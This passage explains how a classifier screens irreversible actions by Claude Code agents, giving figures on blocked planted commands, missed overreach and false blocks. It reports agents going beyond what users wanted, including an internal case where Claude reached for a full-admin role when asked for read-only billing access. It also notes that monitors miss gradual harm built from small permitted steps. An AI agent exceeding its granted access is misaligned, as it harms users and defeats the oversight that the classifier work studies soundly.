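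### Checking before an irreversible action

Someone or something has to check an action that can't be undone before the agent takes it. Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default used a second model, a classifier, for this check on most individual and team plans. In the experiment with planted commands, the classifier blocked 89 percent of them, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent.

The classifier did slightly worse on real cases. In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 actions in which its agent had gone beyond what employees wanted, and the classifier let 17 percent of them through. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

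The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the agent can usually find another way to do the work. Anthropic also reports that business customers using automatic mode produce about 25 percent more code changes, though teams that adopt it may already have been more productive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in automatic mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

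Inside Anthropic, the classifier blocked an action that resembles the cloud example. An employee had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account.

Checks like these focus on single actions that are destructive or hard to undo, so they apply better to the deleted databases than to the exchange argument. An agent that removes one spare server each week takes only small, permitted and reversible steps, but the website still ends up slow. To prevent that, the company has to measure how long customers wait and set a limit, which it can do only if someone has already thought of waiting time.
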